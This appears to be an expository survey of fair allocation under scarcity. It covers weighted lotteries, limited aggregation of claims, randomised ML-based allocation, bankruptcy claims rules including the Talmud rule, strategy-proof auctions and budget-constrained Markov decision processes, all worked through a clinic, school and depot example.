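With one person on one side and *n* on the other, a weighted lottery saves (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) fewer lives on average than always saving the larger group, a loss of less than one life however large *n* is. A coin toss loses half the difference between the groups, so its loss keeps growing with *n*. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, observes that weighted lotteries have perhaps had the least support of the three answers, and defends them against objections including Scanlon's. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe them as a balance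 between comparative fairness, which concerns how people fare relative to one another, and absolute fairness, which makes the numbers matter to some extent.

Weighting a lottery by the strength of claims is much harder than weighting it by numbers. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the weights Broome's account requires are almost impossible to calculate. An agent would have to decide, for example, exactly how much weight to give two years on a waiting list relative to a slightly worse illness. It would not need such exact weights to rank the claims, or to hold an equal lottery among claims it judged about equal.

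Equal lotteries are not always popular either. Brighton and Hove in England caused a public outcry when it used one to allocate school places. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries for such cases on the grounds that they give people with equal claims an equal chance and keep out unjust influences that an auction would let in.

With the budget of 80, when the agent had to fund each part in full or not at all, it could pair the depot with either the clinic or the school for the same total benefit of 74. The equal totals seem to make a coin flip appropriate, but the individual claims can still be very unequal. Suppose the clinic's benefit of 24 consists of 2 for each of 12 patients, while the school's consists of 0.1 for each of 240 pupils. Whether a coin flip is still appropriate depends on whether many small claims can add up to match a few large ones.

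### Many small claims against one large one

Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. They would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014) explains both judgments in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* with a five-step principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, only some claims can be added together across people.

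1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's life, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The agent chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of relevant claims.

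Step 3 combines benefit and need. Step 4 rests on the permission Taurek and Parfit argued about. A person may save herself from paralysis rather than a stranger from death, but she may not let a stranger die to spare herself a headache. So when a life is at stake, a bystander should count claims to be saved from paralysis but ignore headaches, however many there are. Steuwer, who borrows this test from Voorhoeve, points out that people with headaches have no grounds for complaint, since they would not have been permitted to put their own headaches ahead of a stranger's life either.

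The principle has no set threshold for how strong a claim must be to count, so suppose it must be at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim against it. One person has a claim of strength 100. She is competing with either 300 people who each have a claim of strength 1 or ten people who each have a claim of strength 30. Either group's claims add up to 300. With a threshold of 25, the 300 small claims don't count, so the agent helps the one person. The ten claims of strength 30 do count, and together they outweigh hers, so the agent helps the ten.

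| Rule | One claim of 100 against 300 claims of 1 | One claim of 100 against ten claims of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest claim wins | The one | The one |
| Add up all claims | The 300 | The ten |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims | The one | The ten |
| Toss a coin | Even chances | Even chances |

The same threshold breaks the tie between the clinic and the school. If a claim's strength depends only on benefit, each pupil's claim is a twentieth as strong as each patient's, so the pupils' claims do not count and the agent funds the clinic.

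A sharp threshold makes small errors important. If the ten claims had a strength of 24 instead of 30, they would not count at all, and neither would a thousand more like them. An agent can usually only estimate a claim's strength, and a claim estimated at 30 could easily have a true strength of 24.

Parfit suggested instead that small harms seem unable to outweigh a large one because the person facing the large harm would usually end up worst off. To separate the two ideas, he asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Anyone who answers no is probably moved by concern for the worst off rather than by a rule against adding up smaller claims. On this view, an agent would put more effort into measuring how badly off people are and less into choosing a threshold.

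### Trouble with mixed groups

The examples so far have used groups whose members all have equal claims. *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) shows that Voorhoeve's fourth step is ambiguous when claims within a group differ. The agent could compare each claim with the strongest claim on the opposing side, or with the strongest claim on either side. Tomlin argues that both readings lead to bad results. To see this with the threshold of one quarter, suppose claims against death have a strength of 100, claims against severe impairment 30, and claims against mild impairment 10.

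If a claim counts only when it is large enough relative to the strongest claim on the opposing side, adding the same claims to both sides can change which side wins. Ward A has one dying patient with a claim of 100, and Ward B has ten patients facing severe impairment with claims of 30 each, so the agent helps Ward B by 300 to 100. Then 25 patients facing mild impairment, with claims of 10 each, arrive in each ward. Those in Ward A count because their claims are each a third of the strongest claim in Ward B, but those in Ward B don't count because their claims are each only a tenth of the dying patient's. Ward A now wins by 350 to 300.

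Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side avoids that result but produces another. Suppose Ward A has ten patients facing severe impairment, each with a claim worth 30, and Ward B has 40 facing mild impairment, each with a claim worth 10. Ward B wins by 400 to 300. Then a dying patient, whose claim is worth 100, arrives in Ward B. The 40 mild claims are now too weak to count, so Ward B's total falls to 100. The agent helps Ward A instead, and everyone in Ward B, including the dying patient, goes untreated because she arrived.

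Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, replies that the view's internal logic is sound and that its core principles, once clarified, extend well beyond the simple cases. Defenders can generally deny that two choices are the same when the competing claims differ, a strategy Tomlin says Voorhoeve used against a related charge of inconsistency. A mild impairment set against a severe one would then be a different case from a mild impairment set against a death. This makes the theory consistent, but it won't reassure a family whose relative was turned away because someone sicker joined the same ward.

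Joe Horton extended Tomlin's criticism into what he called a fatal dilemma for every view that adds up some claims and not others. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it using four groups: one person who would die, five who would each lose a limb, 100 who would become paraplegic, and 1,000 who would each lose a finger. Four lost limbs count as much as one death. Lost fingers can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. When the agent can help only one of two groups, the results are as follows.

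| The agent chooses between | It helps |
|---|---|
| One death and five lost limbs | The five |
| 100 cases of paraplegia and 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 |
| One death and 1,000 lost fingers | The one |
| 100 cases of paraplegia and five lost limbs | The 100 |

If the groups are merged, the agent must help either the death and paraplegia cases or the limb and finger cases. Some views match the death against the five limbs, then the paraplegia against the fingers, and favor the limbs and fingers. But these views originally favored the dying person over the 1,000 fingers, and merging adds 100 severe claims to the dying person's side and only five weaker ones to the other. Hart agrees with Horton that switching sides after that would be absurd, and thinks Steuwer's own proposal has a version of the same fault.

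The other half of the dilemma is to help the death and paraplegia cases, although each lost its separate contest in the first two rows of the table. Hart argues that nobody who limits aggregation can escape it, because the last two rows give opposite winners from the same four groups, but that it is tolerable. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because players affect one another. Claims also affect one another, since the presence of a dying person changes whether a lost finger counts.

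Hart's analogy explains how the answers can differ, but it gives an agent no way to choose between them. The teams in the football match are settled before kick-off, whereas a fund could consider requests weekly or monthly, and separately or together. Whoever sets the schedule may unintentionally decide who gets help. Simple addition avoids this problem as long as the competing options stay the same, but it lets enough headaches outweigh a life.

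### Randomising what a model recommends

An agent seldom knows exactly how strong a claim is, and often has only a model's prediction. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that many allocations based on such predictions should be partly random for the sake of fairness. Some budget calculations also produce randomised policies, but for a different reason. Usually the people with the highest scores get all the places, and someone just below the cut-off has no chance. Jain and colleagues instead draw one winner at a time, giving each remaining person a chance equal to her score divided by the total of the remaining scores. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the person with the highest score has a 50% chance of getting the first place. If she gets it, the other two have chances of 60% and 40% of getting the second.

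They also stress how uncertain the scores are. A person may get a low score because the training data contained few people like her, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Uncertainty alone is a fairly weak reason for a lottery, because if one person's best available estimate is slightly higher, choosing that person still does best on average. But when estimates are close or unreliable, the agent loses little by not following them, so a modest gain in fairness can justify a lottery.

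Repeated errors are a better reason to let chance decide. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue, so one mistaken score could count against a person at many firms. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people every decision-maker turns down. Suppose four charities each have 25 grants for the same 100 people, who all have similar claims. If the charities share one ranking, the same 25 people win every time and 75 get nothing. If each charity draws lots independently, only about 32 get nothing.

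The draws have to be independent, because four copies of one agent that use the same random seed would pick the same 25 winners. The charities could do better than a lottery by sharing their records and giving each of the 100 people one grant, so the case for randomising is strongest where decision-makers cannot coordinate.

Exclusion can also build up over time. A patient who had good care in the past may now have a longer life expectancy, and so get priority again. A strict ranking makes such errors hard to discover, because the decision-maker sees how well the help works only for the people who receive it.

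Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how much randomising weakens the targeting of help. Among people who had received no help, 44% stayed out of work for at least a year. In the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, the share was 63.3% on average across three types of model. When half the places went to the people with the highest scores and a lottery among people near the cut-off filled the rest, the share among those chosen fell by only about 0.8 percentage points.

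Another method uses disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. The remaining places went by lottery to people whom only some versions ranked in the top quarter, with better odds for those whom more versions had picked. For one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places among 15% of the people and lowered performance by 0.2 points. Randomising the same amount near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points.

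These tests count a place as well used if it goes to someone who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, whether or not the programme would help that person. They therefore measure how many fewer people in need a lottery reaches, but not how much less benefit it produces. Where predicted need is a poor guide to benefit, as in the unemployment services mentioned earlier, a lottery might produce almost as much benefit.

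### When the needier person loses the draw

A lottery can pass over someone the agent knows has the stronger claim. Brad Hooker raised this objection against Broome, using the example of one patient who would die without a medicine and another who would only lose a finger. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to two patients who need the same kidney. If their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%, many people would accept a weighted lottery. If the chances are 99% and 1%, the lottery still gives the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred, which Hooker would call a great unfairness to the first.

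The second lottery seems much worse than the first, but both lower average survival by the same amount. When the chances are 51% and 49%, the lottery picks the weaker candidate 49% of the time and lowers the chance of survival by 2 percentage points each time. When they are 99% and 1%, it picks the weaker candidate 1% of the time and lowers the chance by 98 points. The average loss is 0.98 points in both cases. A lottery between chances of 75% and 25% has a much larger average loss, 12.5 points. So Hooker's objection must be about what happens to one person, who loses an almost certain recovery in a draw that nobody had a good reason to hold.

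Jain and colleagues respond by giving some places directly to the strongest claims and holding the lottery only among claims near the cut-off. In a simulation where most claims were close to average and a quarter of people won a place, this lowered expected utility by about 2% and reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

The objection holds when the gap between two claims is clearly larger than the likely error in measuring it. When the gap is smaller, the agent doesn't know who is needier, so it can't knowingly pass that person over. This fits the earlier proposal by Persad and colleagues to keep lotteries for roughly equal candidates. The objection is also stronger when the loser won't get another chance. A family denied a repair grant this year may get one next year, but a patient passed over for a liver may not live until another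 is available.

Sometimes the agent can reduce the error before deciding. If inspecting the clinic and the school costs 1 and could show that the patients would be far worse off than the pupils, the agent should probably do that before tossing a coin. If it already knows that the patients would be far worse off, it needs neither the inspection nor the coin toss.

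## How can a budget be divided when the claims add up to more than it holds?

An agent can divide money so that every claimant gets something, whereas a hospital with one kidney must rank the patients or draw lots. Economists began to study seriously how to divide money among competing claims after Barry O'Neill published a mathematical version of the problem in 1982, drawing on ancient and medieval legal cases. Thomson (2014) surveys their findings in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*.

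A claims problem consists of a budget *E* and a claim *cᵢ* for each claimant *i*, where the claims add up to at least *E*. An allocation gives each claimant an award *xᵢ* between 0 and *cᵢ*, and the awards must add up to exactly *E*. A claims rule is a formula that returns one such allocation for every claims problem. In the running example, *E* is 80 and the claims are 40 for the clinic, 60 for the school and 100 for the depot, so the budget is 120 short of the total claimed.

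### Four rules

The proportional rule pays every claimant the same fraction λ of its claim:

*xᵢ* = λ*cᵢ*

Here λ is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4, so the clinic gets 16, the school 24 and the depot 40. If the three claims are equally strong, this division fits Broome's requirement to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

The constrained equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed:

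*xᵢ* = min(*cᵢ*, λ)

The agent can hand out money equally until it has paid the smallest claim in full, then divide the rest the same way among the remaining claimants. A budget of 80 runs out before any claim is paid in full, so each claimant gets 26.7. With 150, the clinic would get its full claim of 40, and the school and the depot would get 55 each. No other claims rule makes the awards more equal.

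The constrained equal losses rule equalises what the claimants go without, except that nobody can lose more than their whole claim:

*xᵢ* = max(*cᵢ* − λ, 0)

Splitting the shortfall of 120 equally takes 40 from each claim, which leaves nothing for the clinic, 20 for the school and 60 for the depot. Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish jurist, described both rules. He applied equal awards to creditors whose claims on one debtor have the same date, and equal losses to bidders who back out of an auction and must make up what the seller loses.

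The Talmud rule combines the two and switches between them when the budget reaches half the total claims. Below that point it applies equal awards to half of each claim, and above it every claimant keeps at least half and the losses are as equal as that allows:

*xᵢ* = min(*cᵢ*/2, λ) if *E* is at most half the total claims

*xᵢ* = max(*cᵢ*/2, *cᵢ* − λ) if *E* is larger

Half the total claims is 100, which is more than the budget of 80, so the first line applies. The half-claims are 20, 30 and 50. The agent pays out equally until each claimant has 20, which uses 60 of the budget. The clinic has then received half its claim, so the last 20 is split equally between the school and the depot, and the awards are 20, 30 and 30. If the budget were 120, the shortfall would be 80. The rule would divide that loss in the same way, leaving awards of 20, 30 and 70.

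People's preferences among the rules seem to depend on what the money is for. Thomson describes a survey in which Bosmans and Schokkaert asked people to divide either what was left of a bankrupt firm among its investors or an inadequate pension fund among retirees. Answers were closer to proportional division for the firm and to equal division for the pensions, so a rule that seems fair for one of an agent's budgets may seem unfair for another.

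### The contested garment

The Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law at the core of the Talmud, considers two people holding the same garment. One says all of it is hers, and the other says half of it is his. By claiming only half, he concedes the other half to her. They split the half they both claim, so she gets three quarters of the garment and he gets one quarter. In general, each of two claimants first gets whatever the other does not claim, and they divide the rest equally.

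In a harder case, a man dies owing his three widows 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, they share it equally. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional to their claims. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* refers to 1,500 years of writing about which method could produce all three answers, and credits the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with solving the problem. They proved in 1985 that, for any number of claimants, exactly one allocation agrees with the garment rule for every pair. The Talmud rule produces that allocation. For the budget of 80, each pair can be checked as follows.

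| Pair and claims | Joint award | Conceded | In dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 40, school 60 | 50 | 10, by the clinic | 40 | 20 and 30 |
| Clinic 40, depot 100 | 50 | 10, by the clinic | 40 | 20 and 30 |
| School 60, depot 100 | 60 | Nothing | 60 | 30 and 30 |

Only one such allocation is possible. If there were two, both would add up to 80, so one claimant would get more in the second than in the first, and another would get less. But the garment rule never lowers either of these two claimants' shares when their joint award rises, never raises either share when it falls, and changes neither when it stays the same. The two allocations therefore can't both follow the rule for that pair. The political scientist Marek Kaminski later showed how to build glassware in which liquid representing the estate settles into the correct shares.

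The proof explains the old text very well, but it is a weaker argument for using the rule, because each of the other three rules also agrees with its own two-person version for every pair. To prefer the Talmud rule, a designer has to accept that anyone who claims less than the whole concedes the rest to the other claimant. That makes sense in a dispute over who owns a garment. But the clinic asked for 40 because it needs 40, and in doing so it did not concede the rest of the budget to the school.

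### Properties the rules share, and one they don't

Economists compare rules by which axioms, or general properties, they satisfy. One axiom, equal treatment of equals, requires that claimants with equal claims get equal awards. All four rules satisfy it, but a strict queue does not.

All four rules are also consistent. If some claimants take their awards and leave, applying the same rule to the remaining claimants and money changes nobody's award. *The Talmudic Algorithm* counts this among the attractions of the Talmud rule. An agent can pay the depot first, then recalculate for the clinic and the school without changing what either receives. Compromises between rules can easily lose this property. A designer might average equal awards and equal losses for each pair of claimants, but Thomson proved that no consistent rule for larger groups matches such an average.

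The rules differ when the money arrives in instalments. Suppose the agent gets 40 in January and 40 in June, and each time applies its rule to the unpaid part of each claim. The proportional, equal awards and equal losses rules give the same totals as a single payment of 80. The Talmud rule gives each claimant 13.3 in January and 13.3 in June, for a total of 26.7 each, whereas it would divide a single payment into 20, 30 and 30. To match that division, the agent would have to reapply the rule to the original claims and all the money received so far whenever new money came in, then subtract what it had already paid.

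If the budget comes only in whole units, equal treatment can be impossible, since two claimants with equal claims can't split seven units equally. The agent can keep their awards within one unit of each other or let chance decide who gets the odd one. Thomson cites Hervé Moulin's proof that only one lottery rule, a proportional one, treats equals equally and gives the same chances whether the agent starts afresh or adjusts an earlier division when the budget changes.

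### What the formulas leave out

The formulas use only the claims and the budget, so every award would stay the same even if the depot had no use for its money. Thomson observes that the basic model either ignores what claimants gain from their awards or assumes that the gain is proportional to the money. Judged by the benefit figures from the start of the running example, the four rules perform as follows.

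| Rule | Clinic, school, depot | Benefit if money is divisible | Benefit if each part needs full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16, 24, 40 | 78.4 | 0 |
| Equal awards | 26.7 each | 74.7 | 24 |
| Equal losses | 0, 20, 60 | 68 | 50 |
| Talmud | 20, 30, 30 | 78 | 48 |
| Largest possible benefit | | 82 | 74 |

When money is divisible, the proportional rule comes closest to the maximum, though largely by luck. When each part needs full funding, the rule achieves nothing, because all three claimants get slightly less than their first part requires.

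These rules therefore suit debts and promises better than grants. A creditor has a right to her money whatever she plans to do with it, but if the fund is meant to do good, the agent also needs to know how much benefit each unit of spending produces. Thomson describes work by Moreno-Ternero and Roemer that takes outcomes into account by requiring that nobody get both more money and a better outcome than someone else. This keeps the people with the worst outcomes from also getting less money, but the agent then has to measure outcomes on a common scale, which the simpler rules don't require.

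### Inflated, split and merged claims

So far the claims have been true. But claimants who know the rule may ask for more than they need, as some transplant centres did when they exaggerated how sick their patients were. Claimants that are software agents could try thousands of possible claims before submitting one. For each move, the table shows the claimant's award before and after making it, while the others stay honest.

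| Move | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic doubles its claim to 80 | 16 → 26.7 | No change | 0 → 26.7 | 20 → 26.7 |
| Depot doubles its claim to 200 | 40 → 53.3 | No change | 60 → 80 | No change |
| Depot splits its claim into two of 50 | No change | 26.7 → 40 | 60 → 40 | 30 → 40 |
| Clinic and school merge their claims | No change | 53.3 → 40 | 20 → 40 | 50 → 40 |

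Claimants gain most from exaggerating under equal losses, where the depot can take the whole budget by doubling its claim. They gain least under equal awards, where a larger claim helps only a claimant whose original claim the agent would have met in full. Under the Talmud rule, any part of a claim above the budget doesn't count, so the depot gains nothing by asking for 200, but a smaller claimant can still gain by exaggerating.

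The rules rank differently on how well they resist splitting and merging. Equal awards never rewards merging but often rewards splitting, and a software agent may be able to split its claim by registering a second copy of itself. Equal losses has the opposite weakness. The Talmud rule can reward either, depending on the budget. With 140 to divide, for example, the clinic and the school would get a total of 60 if they claimed separately and 70 if they merged. The proportional rule is essentially the only one immune to both, as O'Neill was the first to notice. That is a strong reason to use it when the agent dividing the budget can't tell who is behind a claim, although it rewards claimants who simply exaggerate.

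Splitting can also happen without dishonesty, because someone has to decide what counts as one claimant. Suppose again that the clinic has 12 patients and the school 240 pupils, and that the agent divides the clinic's claim equally among its patients and the school's equally among its pupils, but treats the depot as one claimant. The equal awards rule then gives the school its full 60, the clinic 18.5 and the depot 1.5. Under the proportional rule, dividing the claims this way doesn't change what each institution gets.

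If nobody checks the claims, the choice of rule may not matter. *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* (Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, 2012) studies games in which claimants choose what to report. It considers rules that, like all four here, pay out the whole budget, treat equal claims equally and never pay a smaller claim more than a larger one. Under these rules, all claimants receive equal awards in every Nash equilibrium without randomised reports, meaning whenever no claimant can gain by changing only its own report.

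If no report may exceed the budget, any of the three claimants can guarantee itself at least a third by asking for all 80, because nobody can then have a larger claim. All three can do this, so nobody can end up with more than a third. An agent that applied the proportional rule to unchecked reports would therefore give each claimant 26.7 and learn nothing about their needs. Inspecting claims, or penalising false ones, probably matters more than choosing between the formulas.

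### O'Neill's game

O'Neill imagined claimants who can't change the size of their claims but can choose which parts of the budget to claim. Unlike money, time on a shared computer has distinct parts. Suppose 80 hours are available, the clinic has a right to 40 and the school to 60, and the depot has not applied. The clinic and the school each choose their hours and split any hour they both choose.

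The two claims total 100 hours, so they must overlap by at least 20. If they overlapped by more, some hours would go unclaimed, and either claimant could gain by swapping a shared hour for an unclaimed one. In equilibrium, the overlap is therefore exactly 20 hours. The clinic gets 20 hours to itself and half of the shared hours, for a total of 30. The school gets 40 to itself and the other half, for a total of 50. The garment rule gives the same division. *Claim games for estate division problems* (Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2013) shows that the equilibrium always matches the garment rule when there are two claimants and neither claims more than the budget.

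With more claimants, they prove a similar result when the budget is at least half the total claims and, again, no claim is larger than the budget. In equilibrium, no hour attracts more than two claimants. If three shared an hour, at least one of them could give up its third and take half of an hour that had only one claimant. So everyone gets at least half their claim. With 120 hours and all three claimants, the game could end in the Talmud allocation of 20, 30 and 70, or in the proportional one of 24, 36 and 60. It could not end in equal awards, which would give the depot only 40 of its 100, or in equal losses, which would give the clinic only 13.3 of its 40.

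The theorem doesn't cover the original example, because 80 is less than half of 200 and the depot claims more than the whole budget. *Non-cooperative solutions for estate division problems* (Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues, 2011) extends the game to claims of that size by letting a player claim the same part several times. In each version, claimants compete by avoiding one another's claims instead of exaggerating their own, but only because someone has already verified how much each may claim.

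### An auction among planning agents

An auction discourages agents from exaggerating their claims by charging them for it. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) presents an auction for agents that need reusable equipment, such as trucks, and that each plan with a Markov decision process (MDP). An agent can't finish its plan until it knows what equipment it will have, and it can't say what the equipment is worth until it has a plan. The MDPs are weakly coupled, meaning that only the shared equipment links them. The auctioneer allocates all the equipment once, before any agent acts.

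In one example, two delivery agents compete for two trucks, a forklift and a mechanic. An agent with only a truck can deliver furniture, which is worth 50 over time. With a forklift as well, it can deliver appliances, which is worth 95.3 to the first agent and 112.4 to the second, because the second earns slightly more per delivery. Neither needs the mechanic if its truck starts in good condition. The best allocation gives each agent a truck and the second agent the forklift, for a total value of 162.4.

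An ordinary auction of this kind would require each agent to value every possible bundle. Three types of equipment make eight bundles, and the number doubles with each additional type. Dolgov and Durfee instead have each agent submit its whole MDP as its bid, and the auctioneer works out the plans and the allocation together. For the delivery agents, this reduces the number of yes-or-no decisions in the calculation from 16 to 6. In larger tests, the method took minutes to solve problems that would otherwise have required agents to list up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles.

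Each agent pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. Without the second agent, the first would have had the forklift and a value of 95.3 instead of 50, so the second pays 45.3. The first agent pays nothing, because the second would do no better without it. If the first agent exaggerates and reports a value of 120 with the forklift, it wins the forklift and lowers the second agent's value by 62.4. It must then pay 62.4 for something worth only 45.3 to it. Under this payment rule, no agent can gain by misreporting its MDP, whatever the others report.

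The auctioneer can also give parts of the calculation to the bidders, but a bidder might return a false answer that favours itself. Dolgov and Durfee therefore have the auctioneer check each answer, which is much quicker than computing it, and punish bidders whose answers are wrong.

### Claimants who cannot pay

The auction finds the best allocation only if bids reflect benefits. Dolgov and Durfee assume that an agent's utility is the value of what it wins minus the price, which implies that losing a unit of money is equally bad for everyone. They also define a bid as what an agent is willing to pay, but public claimants may be unable to pay what a service is worth to them.

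Suppose the agent auctions one day of a repair crew's time. The day would bring a benefit of 24 at the clinic and 10 at the depot, but the clinic has only 5 to spend. The clinic bids 5, the depot bids 10, and the depot wins and pays 5. Because the auction chose the highest bid, the day brings 14 fewer units of benefit than it would have at the clinic. If the people who are worst off also tend to use the poorest institutions, they will lose out in this way repeatedly.

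A designer could give every claimant the same number of tokens to bid with. But if the tokens have no other use, a claimant loses nothing by bidding all of them on anything it wants, so the auction no longer discourages exaggeration. Letting claimants save tokens for later auctions would give them some reason to hold back, though a claimant with an urgent need would still gain little from saving. An auction in money is useless for dividing the 80 itself, since nobody gains by paying 20 to receive 20.

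## How does an agent plan its spending over time?

Claims rules and the truck auction set everyone's share before anyone acts. An agent that pays out money month by month can wait to see which roof leaks, but it has to decide how much to hold back and for whom. A Markov decision process (MDP) already models step-by-step choice under uncertainty, and there are two ways to add a budget to it. One is to record past spending in the state, as Vora and colleagues do in their repair models. The other is to limit what the whole policy may spend, which makes the model a constrained MDP.

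### The budget as one extra line

The usual tool for a constrained MDP is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Wu and Durfee (2010) explain in *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* that this is because the standard methods for solving MDPs are surprisingly hard to extend to constraints without making the model much larger, whereas a linear programme needs only another line for each constraint.

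The unknowns are visit frequencies. For each state *s* and action *a*, *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent will take that action in that state. If *r* is the reward, *c* the cost, *p* the chance of moving between states, α the chance of starting in a state and *B* the budget, the programme is:

maximise Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*)

subject to Σₐ *x*(*s′*, *a*) = α(*s′*) + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s′*

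and Σ *c*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*, with no *x* below zero.

The second line ensures that the agent acts in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, and the third line is the budget constraint.

The agent can calculate its policy from the frequencies. Suppose that, in the solution, the agent repairs a leaking clinic roof an average of 0.3 times and leaves it leaking for a month an average of 0.1 times. The agent then repairs the roof in 75% of the months in which it finds a leak. If a repair costs 40, roof repairs use 12 of the budget on average.

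That 12 is an average, since in any one year the agent will spend nothing, 40 or possibly 80 on the roof. The programme therefore enforces an expected budget, a limit that spending must stay within on average. Most public funds have a hard budget, which spending must never exceed, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from the difference between the two.

### The price of budget

Every limit in a linear programme has a multiplier. De Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, interprets the multiplier on a resource limit as the amount by which the best achievable total would rise with one more unit of the resource. The multiplier therefore measures what a unit of the resource is worth, and an agent can use it to decide who gets funding.

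The example of the clinic, the school and the depot shows how, again assuming that the agent must fund each part of a claim in full or not at all.

| Part | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, first | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Depot, first | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| School, first | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| School, second | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Clinic, second | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Depot, second | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

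The agent announces a price per unit of budget, and each claimant takes the parts that are worth more than they cost at that price. The price is used only in the calculation, so no claimant actually pays it. At a price of 0.9, the clinic and the depot take their first parts, which use 70 units. At 0.7, the school also takes its first part, which raises spending to 100. At exactly 0.8, the school is indifferent between taking that part and leaving it, so this is the right price for a budget of 80. A budget of 60 would have a price of 1.0, and a budget of 110 would have a price of 0.5.

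*Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) applies the same idea to delivery drivers shared among stores. The planner subtracts a price per driver from each store's reward and solves each store's problem separately. It repeats this at different prices to find the best number of drivers for each store at each price.

If the agent has a separate budget for each year, each year has its own price, and the agent can compare them. If a unit of budget is worth 0.5 this year and 1.0 next year, the fund would do more good by saving some of this year's money for next year. An agent that isn't allowed to save can at least report how much good the rule prevents.

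### Planning for each claimant separately

A planner could treat all the claimants as one large MDP, but that model quickly becomes unmanageable. If each building can be in ten conditions, three buildings have 1,000 joint states and 20 buildings have 10²⁰. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* gives the number of joint actions as (*m* + 1)ⁿ for *n* assets with *m* possible repairs each, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 assets and two kinds of repair. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov (2024) note in *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that the time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of claimants.

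The way out is weak coupling, as in the truck auction. When only the budget links the claimants' MDPs, its price is all that each one needs to know about the others. De Nijs describes a method that finds the price without trial and error:

1. Start with any price.
2. For each claimant, find the best policy when every unit spent costs that price.
3. Use a small linear programme to choose the best mix of all the policies found so far that fits the expected budget. Its multiplier is the new price.
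4. Repeat until the price stops changing.

For each claimant, the second step is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP, and the agent can run this step for all claimants at once on separate processors.

Weak coupling is a strong assumption, though. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) models patients this way, and notes that the shared limits are then the only obstacle to modeling each patient as a separate process. The assumption wouldn't hold for an infectious disease, where treating one patient protects others. It also fails if the depot supplies the clinic's medicines, because a planner that models the depot alone will leave out how its closure affects the clinic. The designer can sometimes fix this by merging the depot and clinic into one claimant with a larger model.

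### What a larger share is worth

A constrained MDP gives the best plan for one budget, so it cannot tell the agent how to split money among claimants unless someone solves it again for every possible share. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead compute the value of a claimant's best plan as a function of the budget available to it. They call the model a budgeted MDP. For a claimant in state *i* with budget *b* and *t* steps to go, the value is

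*V*ₜ(*i*, *b*) = max [ *r*(*i*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*j* | *i*, *a*) *V*ₜ₋₁(*j*, *b*ⱼ) ]

where the agent chooses an action *a* and a budget *b*ⱼ for each state *j* that might come next, subject to

*c*(*i*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*j* | *i*, *a*) *b*ⱼ ≤ *b*.

The full model also discounts later rewards. Unlike a fixed allowance, it lets the agent choose *b*ⱼ. Suppose the clinic's roof has a one-in-four chance of leaking by June and a repair would cost 40. As with insurance, the agent can assign 40 to the state with a leak and nothing to the state without one, which uses only 10 of the expected budget.

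Only some budget increases let the agent buy more. If the depot's first part costs 50, a share of 49 buys no more than a share of 0, so 0 and 50 are useful budget levels and 49 is not. Without randomness, a plan's value therefore rises in steps as the budget grows. An agent that may randomise can reach, on average, any point on the straight line between two useful levels, so levels below such a line are no longer useful. Suppose the depot could also have a temporary repair that costs 25 and brings a benefit of 20. Tossing a coin between budgets of 0 and 50 also costs 25 on average but brings an average benefit of 25, so the agent would never choose the temporary repair. But if only 25 were available in total, the temporary repair would be the best the depot could get.

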